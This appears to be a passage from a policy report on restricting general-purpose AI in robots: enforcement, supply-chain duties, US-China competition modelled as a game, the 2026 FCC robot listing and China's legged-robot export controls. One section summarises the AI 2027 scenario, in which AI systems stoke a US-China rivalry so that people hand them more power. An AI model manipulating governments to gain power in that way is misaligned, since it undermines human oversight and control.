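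Regulators could track a robot's onboard computer instead of the robot itself. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how to estimate a chip's location from how quickly it responds to trusted servers. This could help enforce limits on where a robot may go, but it would not show which model the robot was running. It would also detect violations without preventing them.

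Data centers are also easier to monitor because they stay in one place. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart estimate that joint monitoring of a data center's entrances could be ready in under two years. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes checking the traffic on the link that connects a data center to the outside world. Robots have no shared entrance or link to monitor. Inspectors could visit them individually, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that even data center inspections take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Both problems would be much worse for robots in private homes.

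Barnett raises a more basic difficulty. A government can try to stop a dangerous model from being built, because training it takes a large data center. Once the model exists, nobody can prove that every copy is gone, and the government has to control how people use it. A ban on AGI in robots would start at this harder stage, because it would leave AGI legal in offices and laboratories. Copies of the model could be all over the country, and inspectors would have to police just one of their uses.

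### Sharing the duties along the supply chain

No single inspection covers everything, so several researchers want to give duties to every company involved. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in robots that run on large AI models, lists model providers, robot manufacturers, platform operators, integrators, cloud services and the organizations that use the robots. It argues against holding only the users responsible, and notes that after an accident regulators often lack the evidence to tell who caused it.

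*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) makes the broadest case for shared duties. Liu, who directs embodied AI research at an institute in Shenzhen, thinks the main danger is that robots will spread faster than governments can notice and respond. Improving a traditional factory robot, which does one job, helps only that factory, but an improvement to a general model could reach robots in many industries through a software update. The company that controls the model may also be far from where the robot affects people, so a local regulator may be dealing with the wrong company.

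Liu reports that manufacturers worldwide had 177 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees in 2024, and that China installed 295,045 more that year. The report does not show how many of these robots used general-purpose models, so a regulator enforcing a ban would not know from these figures how many robots to check.

Liu would require large users, integrators and platform operators to report which system and model version they use, who supplied it, where it works, what tasks it does and for how many hours. Each company's duties would depend on what it controls. Records would link the model version to the robot's configuration and to what happened at the site, much as software companies already list the components in a program.

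Liu is mostly concerned with jobs and market power and does not propose a ban on AGI, but the same records would help enforce one. The model provider could report customers who control robots, the manufacturer could register each software version, and the integrator could record any changes. An inspector could then look for contradictions, such as when a robot is registered with a small onboard model but its owner buys a lot of computing from a data center.

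Dishonest companies could submit false reports, so Liu wants independent checks on the data. Supply chains also cross borders, so Liu would attach the duties to selling or using a robot in a country, wherever the supplier is based. That would work well for imported robots, but less well for a model downloaded for free. Liu also admits that general-purpose robots are mostly still in research, pilots or early sales, so the lag is still a forecast. Physical machines are slow to install and certify, which may give governments more time than Liu expects.

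However, some laws already lag behind the technology. OpenAI's Astra was controlling robot arms in September 2026, but the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which includes limits on a machine's tasks and movements, generally applies only from January 20, 2027. The main requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

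### Deterring large manufacturers

A ban does not need perfect enforcement to change what large companies do. If cheating would earn a manufacturer $100 million and it had a 10 percent chance of being caught, a fine above $1 billion would make cheating unprofitable on average. A court could also order a recall or stop sales, which might cost more than the fine.

Large manufacturers would be easier to catch. Many employees would know which model was in the robot, and Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, though their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Competitors and journalists could buy the robot and take it apart. A company would also struggle to advertise a robot that does almost anything while claiming that it runs on narrow AI.

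The Volkswagen case offers evidence both for and against the idea that penalties deter cheating. The risk of large penalties did not stop the company from cheating for years. But outside researchers eventually measured its cars' emissions on the road, and the scandal cost it tens of billions of dollars, which presumably gave other manufacturers a reason not to cheat.

Deterrence is much weaker against a hobbyist with a downloaded model, a criminal group or a foreign army. None of them has a brand to protect, and an army may have its government's approval. A ban would therefore not keep AGI out of every robot, but it could keep AGI out of most robots sold in shops, which RAND's proposal is mainly about. It would do less to stop an attacker who installs AGI after the sale, unless the robots also had little onboard compute and strict limits on their connections and updates.

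## The argument that rivals would not stop, 2025 and 2026

An American ban might keep AGI out of most robots sold in American shops, but it would not apply in China, whose companies make most of the world's humanoids. Critics can therefore argue that a ban would greatly harm the United States while preventing very little.

### The case against American restraint

General-purpose robots could do work that is hard to staff, and armies could use them too, so a country with many good ones would be richer and stronger. China already makes far more humanoids than the United States. If American companies had to leave AGI out of their robots and Chinese companies did not, buyers in other countries would probably choose Chinese robots. Chinese companies would then earn the money and collect the data to build better ones. AGI-run robots would still spread around the world, but nearly all would depend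 on Chinese companies.

Sobolik (2025) presents much of this case in *Embodied AI: How the US Can Beat China to the Next Tech Frontier*, written for the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank. Sobolik expects the country that dominates embodied AI over the next decade to have "a considerable economic advantage". Sobolik considers it unlikely that robots will destroy humanity, and much more likely that Beijing will use its AI to steal technology, sabotage infrastructure and spy on Americans.

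The report compares this competition to the race for the atomic bomb and argues that a Soviet monopoly on the bomb would have let Stalin extend his power further into Europe. That comparison probably exaggerates the value of a head start in robots. A country with inferior robots can copy better ones or catch up over several years, whereas a country with the only atomic bomb can threaten everyone else.

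The military part of the case relies on writings by Chinese researchers. Sobolik quotes one who expects little from a single humanoid in an attack but "a leap in attack capabilities" from large groups. Another analyst calls casualties in street fighting the biggest obstacle to taking Taiwan. These writings are good evidence that people around the Chinese military are interested in humanoids, but not that humanoids can fight.

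American robotics companies told Congress much the same in 2026. At a House hearing in March, Matthew Malchano of Boston Dynamics said that Chinese companies showing humanoids at that year's Consumer Electronics Show appeared to outnumber American ones by five to one, according to The Star's *US sounds alarm over China's humanoid robots amid security concerns* (2026). In May, his colleague Brendan Schulman said numbers matter because robots in use generate data that makes later robots better (Bloomberg Government's *Boston Dynamics Calls for DC Support as Robot Rivalries Heat Up* (2026)). In July, Michael Robbins, who heads a trade association for drone and robot companies, warned another House hearing that the more Chinese robots Americans owned, the harder it would be to change policy (IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026)).

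The witnesses mostly wanted a national strategy, public support or barriers to Chinese robots, all of which would help their own companies. They were not discussing a ban on AGI in controllers. Robbins's point about delay even supports such a ban, which would also be cheaper to introduce before people own millions of robots.

Vermeer and colleagues share many of these worries. They think the benefits of capable robots outweigh the risks in most settings. They also think Beijing might gain robot insiders across the United States if Chinese companies became the main suppliers. They suggest that Washington could secure its supply chains, take a bigger part in setting robotics standards and monitor Chinese investment in American robotics companies.

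But they do not conclude that the United States should leave its own robots unrestricted. A domestic rule could make the robots in their port attack less dangerous whatever China does. If the rule also applied to imports, a Chinese company could not undercut American ones in the United States by selling a robot that runs AGI. In any case, the United States banned new imports of foreign-made humanoids in July 2026. American companies would still lose sales abroad, and American buyers would get less capable robots.

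### How far ahead China is

Companies shipped about 2,500 humanoids worldwide in 2024. For 2025, the London consultancy Omdia first estimated that the Shanghai company AgiBot shipped over 5,100, or 39 percent of the market, which implies a total of about 13,000. Unitree shipped 4,200 and Shenzhen's UBTECH 1,000, according to CGTN (2026). By July 2026, Omdia put the 2025 total at around 15,000, with more than 5,000 each for AgiBot and Unitree. ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) reports that American companies such as Tesla and Figure AI had each shipped a few hundred or fewer, and cites an estimate from the bank Barclays that China accounted for about 85 percent of humanoid deployments in 2025.

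The counts for the first half of 2026 are much further apart.

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide | over 97% |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 worldwide | at least 86% |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 worldwide | 95% |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | over 30,000 from Chinese companies | – |
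| Committee of 100 | over 40,000 from China | 97% |

The lowest figure comes from TechNode (2026), and the next from Counterpoint Research (2026). Counterpoint's 86 percent covers only the five largest companies, all Chinese. Koetsier (2026) reports the research firm IDC's figures in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*. The last two counts come from Chinese industry bodies. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites the Alliance, and Tao and Zhang (2026) cite the Committee in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*.

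The three research firms' published growth rates imply similar totals for the first half of 2025, between about 4,700 and 5,600, so their totals have diverged mainly over 2026. One likely reason is that they define a humanoid differently. Galbot, a Chinese company third on Counterpoint's list, sells a robot with two arms and wheels instead of legs, which one firm might count and another leave out. The Chinese industry bodies may use an even broader definition, and they also have an interest in reporting a large number.

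IDC's figures seem to conflict. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) also cites IDC but reports a much lower share for China. The lower figure probably counts robots sold in China and the higher one robots made by Chinese companies. If so, Chinese companies sold roughly 4,000 humanoids abroad in six months, far more than any American company shipped in all of 2025.

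These disagreements hardly affect the competition argument, because Chinese companies have most of the market in every count. How buyers use the robots matters more. Counterpoint found that over 60 percent went to entertainment, performances, research and collecting training data. Only 13 percent, or about 2,900 robots, went to manufacturing, whereas China installed more than 295,000 conventional industrial robots in 2024. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses above 70 percent, but that could include robots rented out to dance at events. China therefore leads in humanoids, but its lead has so far brought little of the economic advantage that Sobolik describes.

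The United States is ahead in AI models. OpenAI's Astra beat every specialized model on the RoboDojo leaderboard. *Embodied AI: China's Big Bet on Smart Robots* (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, lists limited access to advanced chips among China's main weaknesses. Nextgov's *US needs to flesh out strategy to counter China's robotics advances* (2026) quotes a speaker at a House hearing who said that America "may still be winning the race to build the brains" but was losing on the bodies.

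The two industries also depend on each other. Nvidia's humanoid design of June 2026 uses a body from Unitree, and Representative Haley Stevens told the House hearing that American companies often assemble their robots from Chinese parts. Chinese companies need European and Japanese ball screws, which turn a motor's rotation into straight movement.

A ban on AGI in robot controllers would hold the United States back in models, where it is strongest, and would not affect China's advantage in hardware. An equally strict limit on strength or mobility would not have this drawback. However, the American lead in models gives Washington some leverage. If American companies refused to let foreign robots use their hosted models, Chinese robot makers would have to rely on Chinese models or on ones that anyone can download.

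### Why China would find this limit costly

Most leading AI companies in the United States have tried to reach AGI through language models, but many Chinese researchers think that AI also needs a body. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains their reasoning. Language models learn from descriptions of the world, which are incomplete and sometimes wrong, while a robot can push a cup and record what happens. The robot should therefore make up fewer facts, and it can gather data that nobody has written down and share what it learns with other robots over a network.

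CSET cites prominent scientists who hold this view. Lu Cewu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang He of Peking University call the lack of physical interaction a bottleneck on the path to AGI. Tan Tieniu, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, calls embodied intelligence "the only way for the sustainable development of artificial intelligence".

The same view appears in some official documents. In October 2024, China's National Library of Standards issued a guide that grades embodied intelligence in stages, ending with AGI. A ban on AGI in robots would forbid that last stage. The government added embodied AI to its annual work report in March 2025, and the Communist Party's Central Committee chose it for faster development that October. The city of Beijing has launched a 15-year fund of 100 billion yuan, about $14 billion, for AI and robotics.

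Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer say China hopes to get five things from embodied AI: economic growth, help with an aging population, a stronger military, foreign dependence on Chinese suppliers, and AGI. A limit on general-purpose AI in robots could affect this whole program, while a limit on chatbots would leave most of it intact. American companies that have bet on language models would lose more from a limit on chatbots. Negotiators would therefore have trouble finding a single limit that burdens both countries about equally.

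China may have less to lose than these statements suggest. Scientists who work on robots have an interest in saying that AGI requires robots. Astra's results are also some evidence against the theory, since it handled open-ended robot tasks much better than models trained on robot data. CSET notes that Chinese researchers count simulated bodies as embodiment, so much of the research could continue even if no robot outside a laboratory ran AGI.

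### The logic in numbers

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to keep AGI out of their robots ("restrain") or put it in ("deploy"). The numbers below are invented, and higher numbers are better for the country making the choice.

| | Rival restrains | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3 | 0 |
| **Deploy** | 4 | 1 |

A country that deploys gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival deploys too. Deploying is better either way, so both countries deploy and get 1 each, even though they would have got 3 each by holding back. People who say that rivals would not stop usually have this situation, the prisoner's dilemma, in mind. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each country would gain by breaking it.

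Suppose that deploying alone is dangerous, perhaps because the country might lose control of its robots, and that this lowers the payoff for deploying alone from 4 to 2. If *p* is the chance that the rival restrains, then on average restraining is worth 3*p* and deploying is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraining is therefore better when *p* is above one half. At 40 percent, restraining is worth 1.2 and deploying 1.4. At 60 percent, restraining is worth 1.8 and deploying 1.6.

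In this version, verification can decide the outcome. Neither country wants to deploy if the other restrains, but each will restrain only if it thinks the other probably will too. If inspections raised a government's estimate of that probability from 40 to 60 percent, its best choice would change from deploying to restraining, even though the robots were worth the same. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this kind of situation a trust dilemma and argue that it describes the race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does.

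Verification can help even when deploying alone is worth 4. Suppose a country secretly deploys, its rival finds out with probability *d*, and the rival then deploys too, leaving both with 1. Cheating is worth 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 4 − 3*d*, which is less than 3 once *d* exceeds one third. This assumes that the rival can respond before the cheater has gained much, which is fairly plausible with robots. A country that already had millions of narrow robots could respond quickly with the same kind of overnight update that makes a ban so hard to check. The assumption that the rival would detect cheating is weaker, because illegal robots are so hard to tell from legal ones.

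The danger could also come mainly from a country's own robots, as in RAND's port attack. If that danger lowered each payoff for deploying by 2, deploying would be worth 2 or −1 and restraining 3 or 0, so restraint would be better whatever the rival did. This is the strongest reply to the claim that restraint only makes sense if China restrains too, but it depends on the danger being large, and nobody has measured it.

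Formal models of AI races go back at least to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman examine how competing teams' abilities, hostility to each other and uncertainty affect how much safety they sacrifice. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, adds the incentives that make countries race in the first place.

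In their model, the country that develops AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both proceed at the same speed, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one rushes, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Rushing alone gains a country (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) on average, but if either country rushes, both lose *c* because of the extra danger. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the gain is 2. If *c* is less than 2, each country does better by rushing, whatever the other does. If *c* is more than 2, each does better by being cautious if the other is cautious, but still does better by rushing if the other rushes.

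The model is about developing AGI, and robots differ from AGI in two ways that partly offset each other. Only one country can be first to AGI, but many can sell good robots, so the gap between *A* and *B* is probably smaller for robots, which makes restraint easier. But when Abraham and colleagues modelled the race over many rounds, restraint became harder to sustain if rushing brought larger gains in the meantime. That may apply to robots, which can earn money as soon as a company sells them.

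Another RAND analysis, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), reaches a less hopeful conclusion. It models the United States and China in a single-round game and finds that cooperation would produce the most growth, but that each country does best by sabotaging the other.

*AI 2027*, the scenario behind Butler's proposed treaty, shows what the prisoner's dilemma might look like with robots. In its arms-race ending, the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI systems can build robots and weapons without the usual regulations. Each government accepts this because it fears the other's build-up. The AI systems encourage the rivalry, which persuades people to give the systems more power. The scenario is useful for illustrating how two governments could each make a defensible choice and together lose control, but its events are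 invented, so it is not evidence that they would.

### Whether China might match American restraint

China may not be racing to build AGI. Speakers at the Federation of American Scientists meeting in September 2025 thought AGI played a smaller role in Chinese strategy than in Silicon Valley's. China's "AI Plus" program instead aims to spread good-enough AI through factories, hospitals and other existing industries. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) similarly describes the competition as a marathon to put AI to use, not a sprint to AGI. If that is right, China might accept a ban on AGI in robots fairly easily, since narrow AI could do most of what it wants.

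CSET's evidence suggests the opposite, because it describes scientists who want AGI and believe that robots will help them reach it. The two accounts are compatible if the scientists care more about AGI than the leadership does. The work report named embodied AI as an industry of the future, which is mainly an economic aim. But a country can compete hard without racing toward AGI, and China's strategy of wide adoption has gone furthest in robots. If Washington proposed a ban, Beijing might therefore suspect that it was meant to slow China's factories.

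Speakers at the same meeting also thought companies were driving the competition more than governments were. A national ban would stop American companies from pushing one another to deploy, but it would not reduce the pressure from Chinese companies.

A shared fear of losing control could give both governments a reason to cooperate. Participants at the meeting heard of growing concern about advanced AI among Chinese policymakers, and a 2025 Chinese roadmap for embodied AI includes safety among its 15 research priorities. Abraham and colleagues stress, however, that each side has to know the other sees the danger. If Beijing believed Washington shared Sobolik's view of the risk, it would expect the United States to deploy and would have little reason to hold back.

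A civilian ban would be less threatening to both sides if it exempted their armies, as RAND's ban on armed, AGI-enabled robots would. Neither government would then have to weaken its military to make homes safer. But much of a country's military strength in robots would come from its civilian industry, which provides the factories, engineers and data. The Chinese army's robot dogs, for example, were civilian products. An exemption would also put AGI-run robots on military bases, where a rival could not inspect them, and officials might worry about how quickly the same software could spread to civilian robots.

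How much the United States would lose depends on how much better a general-purpose model is than narrow AI at the jobs people want done. The loss would currently be small in factories. Specialized models can still beat Astra at precise work and long sequences, and Counterpoint expects factories and warehouses to use humanoids mainly for standardized tasks such as handling, sorting and inspection. Narrow robots would also keep collecting data, so a ban would not entirely stop the learning Schulman described.

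Homes and elder care are different, because no two homes are alike and general-purpose models are much better at unfamiliar tasks. A ban that cost little when Congress passed it might also be expensive a year later, since Astra's leap over its predecessor came with a single new model. Congress could limit that risk by making the ban expire unless lawmakers renewed it, or by lifting it if China deployed AGI in its own robots. American companies would still need time to catch up if they had built only narrow machines during the ban.

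## US import bans and Chinese export controls in 2026

The first broad legal restrictions on advanced robots came in 2026 and mostly concern trade. In July, the United States closed its market to most new foreign-made robot models. In November, China announced that companies would need licenses to export some legged robots. Neither measure limits how intelligent a robot may be, so an American company can still put the most capable AI available into a humanoid and sell it in the United States.

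### The GUARD Act

On June 3, 2026, Representatives John Moolenaar, Jay Obernolte and Jennifer McClellan introduced the Guarding the U.S. Against Adversarial Robotics Dominance (GUARD) Act. The stated purpose of the bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 9129* (2026), is to add certain communications equipment and services for humanoid and four-legged robots to the "covered list" of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and telecommunications. The list contains equipment and services that the government considers an unacceptable risk to national security.

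The bill would give national security agencies one year to review such robots from hostile countries. If an agency found an unacceptable risk, the FCC would have 30 days to add the product to the list. If the agencies missed the deadline, the FCC would have to add everything under review, according to PolicyRisk's *GUARD Act of 2026*.

This default is the most powerful part of the bill. A product usually stays on sale while officials review it, but under the bill a delay would lead to a ban. An administration that wanted to keep Chinese humanoids on the market would have to finish the review and find the risk acceptable. The drawback is that the FCC could ban robots that nobody had examined.

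Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, said that Chinese robots contain "backdoors" for spying and that state subsidies let their makers undercut American companies. Two of the bill's supporters listed in Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports* (2026), Agility Robotics and a trade association for makers of uncrewed vehicles, would benefit from less competition.

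The House held a hearing on the bill in July. Moolenaar urged Congress to pass it quickly, before Chinese robots reached American homes and workplaces, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Legislative Hearing Spotlights Moolenaar's Bill Banning Dangerous Robots*. PolicyRisk lists the bill as still in committee.

The House passed a version of the annual defense bill that tells the Pentagon to start determining whether to ban Chinese robots nationwide, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Effort to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House-Passed NDAA*. The provision does not itself ban anything, and it still needs the Senate's agreement and the president's signature to become law.

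### The FCC listing

The executive branch acted without either bill. The White House convened a group of national security agencies, which sent the FCC a formal finding about foreign-made robots on July 27. The next day, the FCC added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to the covered list (DA 26-786). The FCC must act on such a finding, so the White House group effectively made the decision.

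The FCC's notice (2026) quotes two reasons from the finding: dependence on foreign suppliers could disrupt the economy and national security, and attackers could exploit a robot's network connection to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots". The second reason is very close to the hijacking that worried Vermeer and colleagues.

Part of the evidence for adding foreign-produced advanced robotic devices to the FCC's Covered List was a 2026 security flaw that exposed camera feeds and indoor maps from thousands of household robots, according to the law firm Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*. An American robot could just as easily have such a flaw, and the listing would not address it.

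The covered list originally named companies, such as the Chinese telecommunications manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. In December 2025 the FCC began listing whole categories of foreign-made products, starting with drones and adding internet routers in March 2026. The robot listing also covers a whole category, so it applies to German robots as well as Chinese ones, though Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* says China is widely understood to be the target.

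The listing is therefore much broader than the GUARD Act, which covers only humanoids and four-legged robots from hostile countries. The bill would add few restrictions, except possibly on services, such as a foreign company's remote control platform, because the bill mentions services and the FCC listed only devices.

### What counts as an advanced robotic device

The law firm Steptoe sets out the definition. A machine has to meet every one of these conditions:

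| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Type | A mechanical mobile device, such as a humanoid, a four-legged robot or an autonomous wheeled robot |
| Movement | Can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground |
| Control | Works at a distance from a human operator, following commands, sensor data or both |
| Weight | Over 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station |
| Sensor | Can perceive its surroundings |
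| Connection | Can connect to a network, by wire or wirelessly, at 200 kilobits per second or more |
| Software | Controls navigation, perception of movement, data collection or remote command, whether it runs on the robot or elsewhere |

The definition excludes networked road vehicles, trains, drones, underwater vehicles, medical devices such as powered wheelchairs, and robots that stay in one place, which include most factory arms.

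Nearly all modern mobile robots meet these conditions, so the word "advanced" is misleading. The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* points out that the conditions cover Roombas and robotic lawn mowers. The software condition lists AI model weights (parameters) as only one kind of software that counts, so a robot vacuum with a simple navigation program meets it, as does a humanoid running a frontier model.

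Under the connection requirement, a foreign humanoid with a very capable model onboard would fall outside the definition if it had no network connection, or only a very slow one. Few companies are likely to sell such a robot, because even a wired network port could count as a connection. But the rule fits a concern about foreign remote access much better than one about what the robot could do by itself.

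A robot counts as "foreign-produced" unless the manufacturer makes it in the United States and American components account for more than 65 percent of the cost of all its components. The threshold rises to 75 percent in 2029. If a humanoid's components cost $40,000, the American ones must cost more than $26,000 now and more than $30,000 from 2029. Parts from allies count as foreign, so Japanese ball screws reduce the American share just as Chinese ones do. Since American companies often build their robots from Chinese parts, some humanoids assembled in the United States may well count as foreign-produced.

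The listing does not cover components sold separately, however. An American manufacturer can still import Chinese motors and batteries as long as the finished robot passes the test. Where the robot was designed also does not matter, according to Sidley. A Chinese company could in principle sell its own design freely by building it in an American factory from mostly American parts.

### How a radio rule keeps a robot off the market

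Most electronic devices give off radio waves that can interfere with other equipment, so they need FCC authorization before anyone may import, market or sell them in the United States. The FCC cannot authorize anything on the covered list. The FCC (2026) explains in a fact sheet that this keeps new devices out of the American market, although the list does not prohibit owning or using them.

Models that already had authorization on July 28 can stay on sale, and their owners can keep using them. Sidley warns that this protection does not cover robots that were finished but still waiting for authorization. The listing does not restrict sales to the federal government, so a federal agency could buy a new Chinese robot that a warehouse could not, unless another rule prevented it, such as the Pentagon's ban on contracts with Unitree.

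Rules that took effect in December 2025 barred manufacturers from modifying approved devices in categories on the covered list. Without an exception, Chinese robots in American homes could not have received even security patches. On the day of the listing, the FCC waived this restriction until at least January 1, 2029, for software updates that protect consumers. The waiver does not cover hardware changes.

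The FCC therefore already has a legal means of stopping a robot's software updates, a power that RAND's proposal would need. But using it would have left thousands of robots vulnerable to hackers, and the FCC chose to allow the patches. It is less clear whether the waiver covers an update that gives a robot new abilities. Steptoe says the permitted updates are those that keep a device working, such as security fixes and changes for new operating systems.

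### Conditional approval

A foreign manufacturer can still sell a new model if the Pentagon (officially the Department of War) decides the model poses no unacceptable risk. The manufacturer must apply by January 1, 2028. It must name its directors, main owners and any foreign government with influence over it. It must list every component and its country of origin, say who is responsible for software updates, and explain why it does not make the robot in the United States.

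The application must also include a schedule for moving production to the United States, with planned spending and hiring. The Pentagon considers this commitment when deciding whether to approve the robot. If it does, the manufacturer must report its progress every quarter. A company that breaks the terms can lose its approval and its right to apply again.

Steptoe's list of required information does not cover what the robot can do or how general its AI is. A manufacturer could presumably satisfy the Pentagon by promising to build a US factory, then put a more capable AI model in every robot made there. The question about software updates is the most relevant to safety, because the answer would show who could change a robot after the sale.

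The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots?* defends the listing mainly as a security measure but also welcomes its effect on industry. It argues that the government acted before foreign robots became as hard to remove as foreign telecommunications equipment, and that American companies now have a protected market in which to develop secure and affordable robots. The argument about timing is strong, and RAND makes a similar point about setting standards early. But protection from competition gives manufacturers no particular reason to make their robots secure.

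### A delivery robot and a humanoid

A hypothetical delivery robot from abroad weighs 50 pounds, has no arms, and carries sandwiches along sidewalks using a camera, a cellular connection and narrow AI. A hypothetical humanoid made in the United States has skilled hands and runs the most capable general-purpose model on the market. American parts account for 70 percent of the humanoid's component costs.

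| Rule | Foreign delivery robot | American humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| FCC listing | No new models without Pentagon approval | Not covered |
| RAND's sample ban on AGI in controllers | Allowed | Forbidden if the model counts as AGI |
| RAND's principle of least functionality | Probably acceptable | Hard to justify for a single job |

The humanoid needs only the ordinary FCC authorization. Its maker does not have to show the Pentagon anything and could replace the model with a better one the following week. Yet RAND's concern would apply especially to the humanoid, because a hijacker could use it for almost any task that a person can do with two hands.

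Even a delivery robot can do harm. RAND's imagined port attack relied mostly on simple machines, and a foreign manufacturer could block many streets by sending one bad update to ten thousand delivery robots. Vermeer and colleagues also worried about dependence on Chinese suppliers. The FCC listing addresses part of their concern by reducing the chance that a foreign government controls American robots through their manufacturer, but it does nothing about an AGI that breaks into American robots or a criminal who hijacks one.

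### China's export controls

China objected to the American ban immediately. On July 29, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised "necessary measures" (The Star, *Beijing slams robot ban*, 2026). The commerce ministry urged Washington to withdraw the decision and threatened to retaliate (Tolomia, *China is threatening retaliation over the U.S. ban on foreign humanoid robots*, 2026).

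On November 30, China's commerce ministry and customs agency announced their own export controls, which take effect on December 29. Exporters will need a license to send certain legged robots to any country. The announcement, *商务部 海关总署公布对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制的决定* (Ministry of Commerce, 2026), sets separate thresholds for robots that walk on feet and robots with wheels on their legs, and meeting any one threshold is enough to require a license.

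| Feature | Robots with feet | Robots with wheeled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight with battery | 80 kg or more | 80 kg or more |
| Weight without battery | 65 kg or more | 65 kg or more |
| Stable operation | At 55°C or above, or −30°C or below | Same |
| Communications | Radio set or satellite link | Same |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
| Range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
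| Jump length | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
| Climbing height | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

Unlike the FCC's definition, these controls set capability limits, but only for a robot's body. They apply only to exports, so a Chinese company can sell the same robot to a Chinese buyer without a license.

The controls on finished robots exclude one-legged and two-legged machines unless several can combine into a robot that the controls cover. Humanoids are therefore mostly exempt. Associated Press' *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* (2026) attributes this to their limited military potential. That is plausible because advanced humanoids still easily fall over or drop things, though some researchers around the Chinese military expect them to have more military potential. China also has most of the world market for humanoids, so its government had a commercial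 reason to exempt them.

The controls also cover robot joints designed specifically for the controlled robots, if the joints exceed both 200 newton-meters of torque (turning force) and 100 newton-meters per kilogram of their own weight. The second condition limits the controls to joints that are light for their strength. The controls do not cover joints designed for humanoids, so American humanoid makers can probably keep buying them.

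The rules for software and know-how are much broader. Exporters will need licenses for four kinds of software designed specifically for any legged robot, including humanoids: operating systems, simulators, platforms that link robots to data centers, and systems for collecting data and training models. They will also need licenses for ten kinds of technology, including dexterous hands, navigation, task decision-making and group coordination. Motion control for basic research is exempt.

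This part of the Chinese rules comes closest to regulating a robot's intelligence, but it sets no capability threshold. The phrase "designed specifically" also excludes most general-purpose models, because a model that can both run a robot and draft a contract was not designed only for robots. A simple task planner for a robot dog could therefore need a license even though a far more capable general-purpose model would not.

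The treatment of humanoids is also confusing. A company can export the finished robot without a license but would need one to export the operating system separately. The announcement does not specify how the rule applies to software already installed in a humanoid, or to updates the manufacturer later sends abroad. If such updates need licenses, Beijing would have some control over what Chinese robots abroad learn to do.

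The commerce ministry cites national security and non-proliferation as its reasons for the controls. Its spokesperson said that the robots and parts have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and promised to approve applications that meet the requirements, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). The Chinese army has filmed itself using robot dogs for other tasks too. The two it took to Cambodia in 2024 were too light to meet the weight threshold, though they might have met another threshold.

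The timing of China's export rules suggests retaliation, but their content is only weak evidence for it, because they apply to every country and exclude the humanoids that Washington had just banned. China had also already retaliated in other ways. *准入式贸易管控* (蒋, 熊 and 叶, 2026), written for a Chinese law firm in August, says the commerce ministry had taken a series of countermeasures against the FCC's actions. Rui Ma, who runs a firm that analyzes Chinese technology, told the Associated Press that China wants to keep sensitive technology from foreign militaries and that governments increasingly treat robotics as strategic, like semiconductors and AI.

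### Effects so far

The American ban has probably done little damage to China's robot industry. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at Omdia, expected it to disrupt Chinese companies' American sales in the short term but called the overall impact "minimal", because many of them had never counted on selling much there. Humanoid.guide's *US bans new humanoid robot imports from foreign makers* reports his view and adds that many of these companies see Europe as their main destination. The shipment figures support Su's view, since Chinese companies sell most of their humanoids at home. Models that the FCC had already approved also remain on sale, so the ban will take full effect only gradually, as those models become outdated.

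The import ban could unintentionally slow American work on general-purpose robots a little. American software developers rely heavily on Chinese robots to develop embodied AI, according to Caixin's *U.S. Takes Aim at Chinese Robot-Makers With Sweeping Import Ban* (2026). They can keep using approved models, but a laboratory that wants a new Chinese humanoid will have to wait for Pentagon approval or buy a more expensive robot elsewhere.

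American robot companies welcomed the FCC's action. The FCC collected statements of support, including one from Boston Dynamics' Brendan Schulman praising its "bold leadership action". If the protected market brings in more investment, as supporters hope, American companies will build more capable robots sooner. From RAND's point of view, that would be a mixed result, because fewer robots would be under foreign control but more robots might run AGI.

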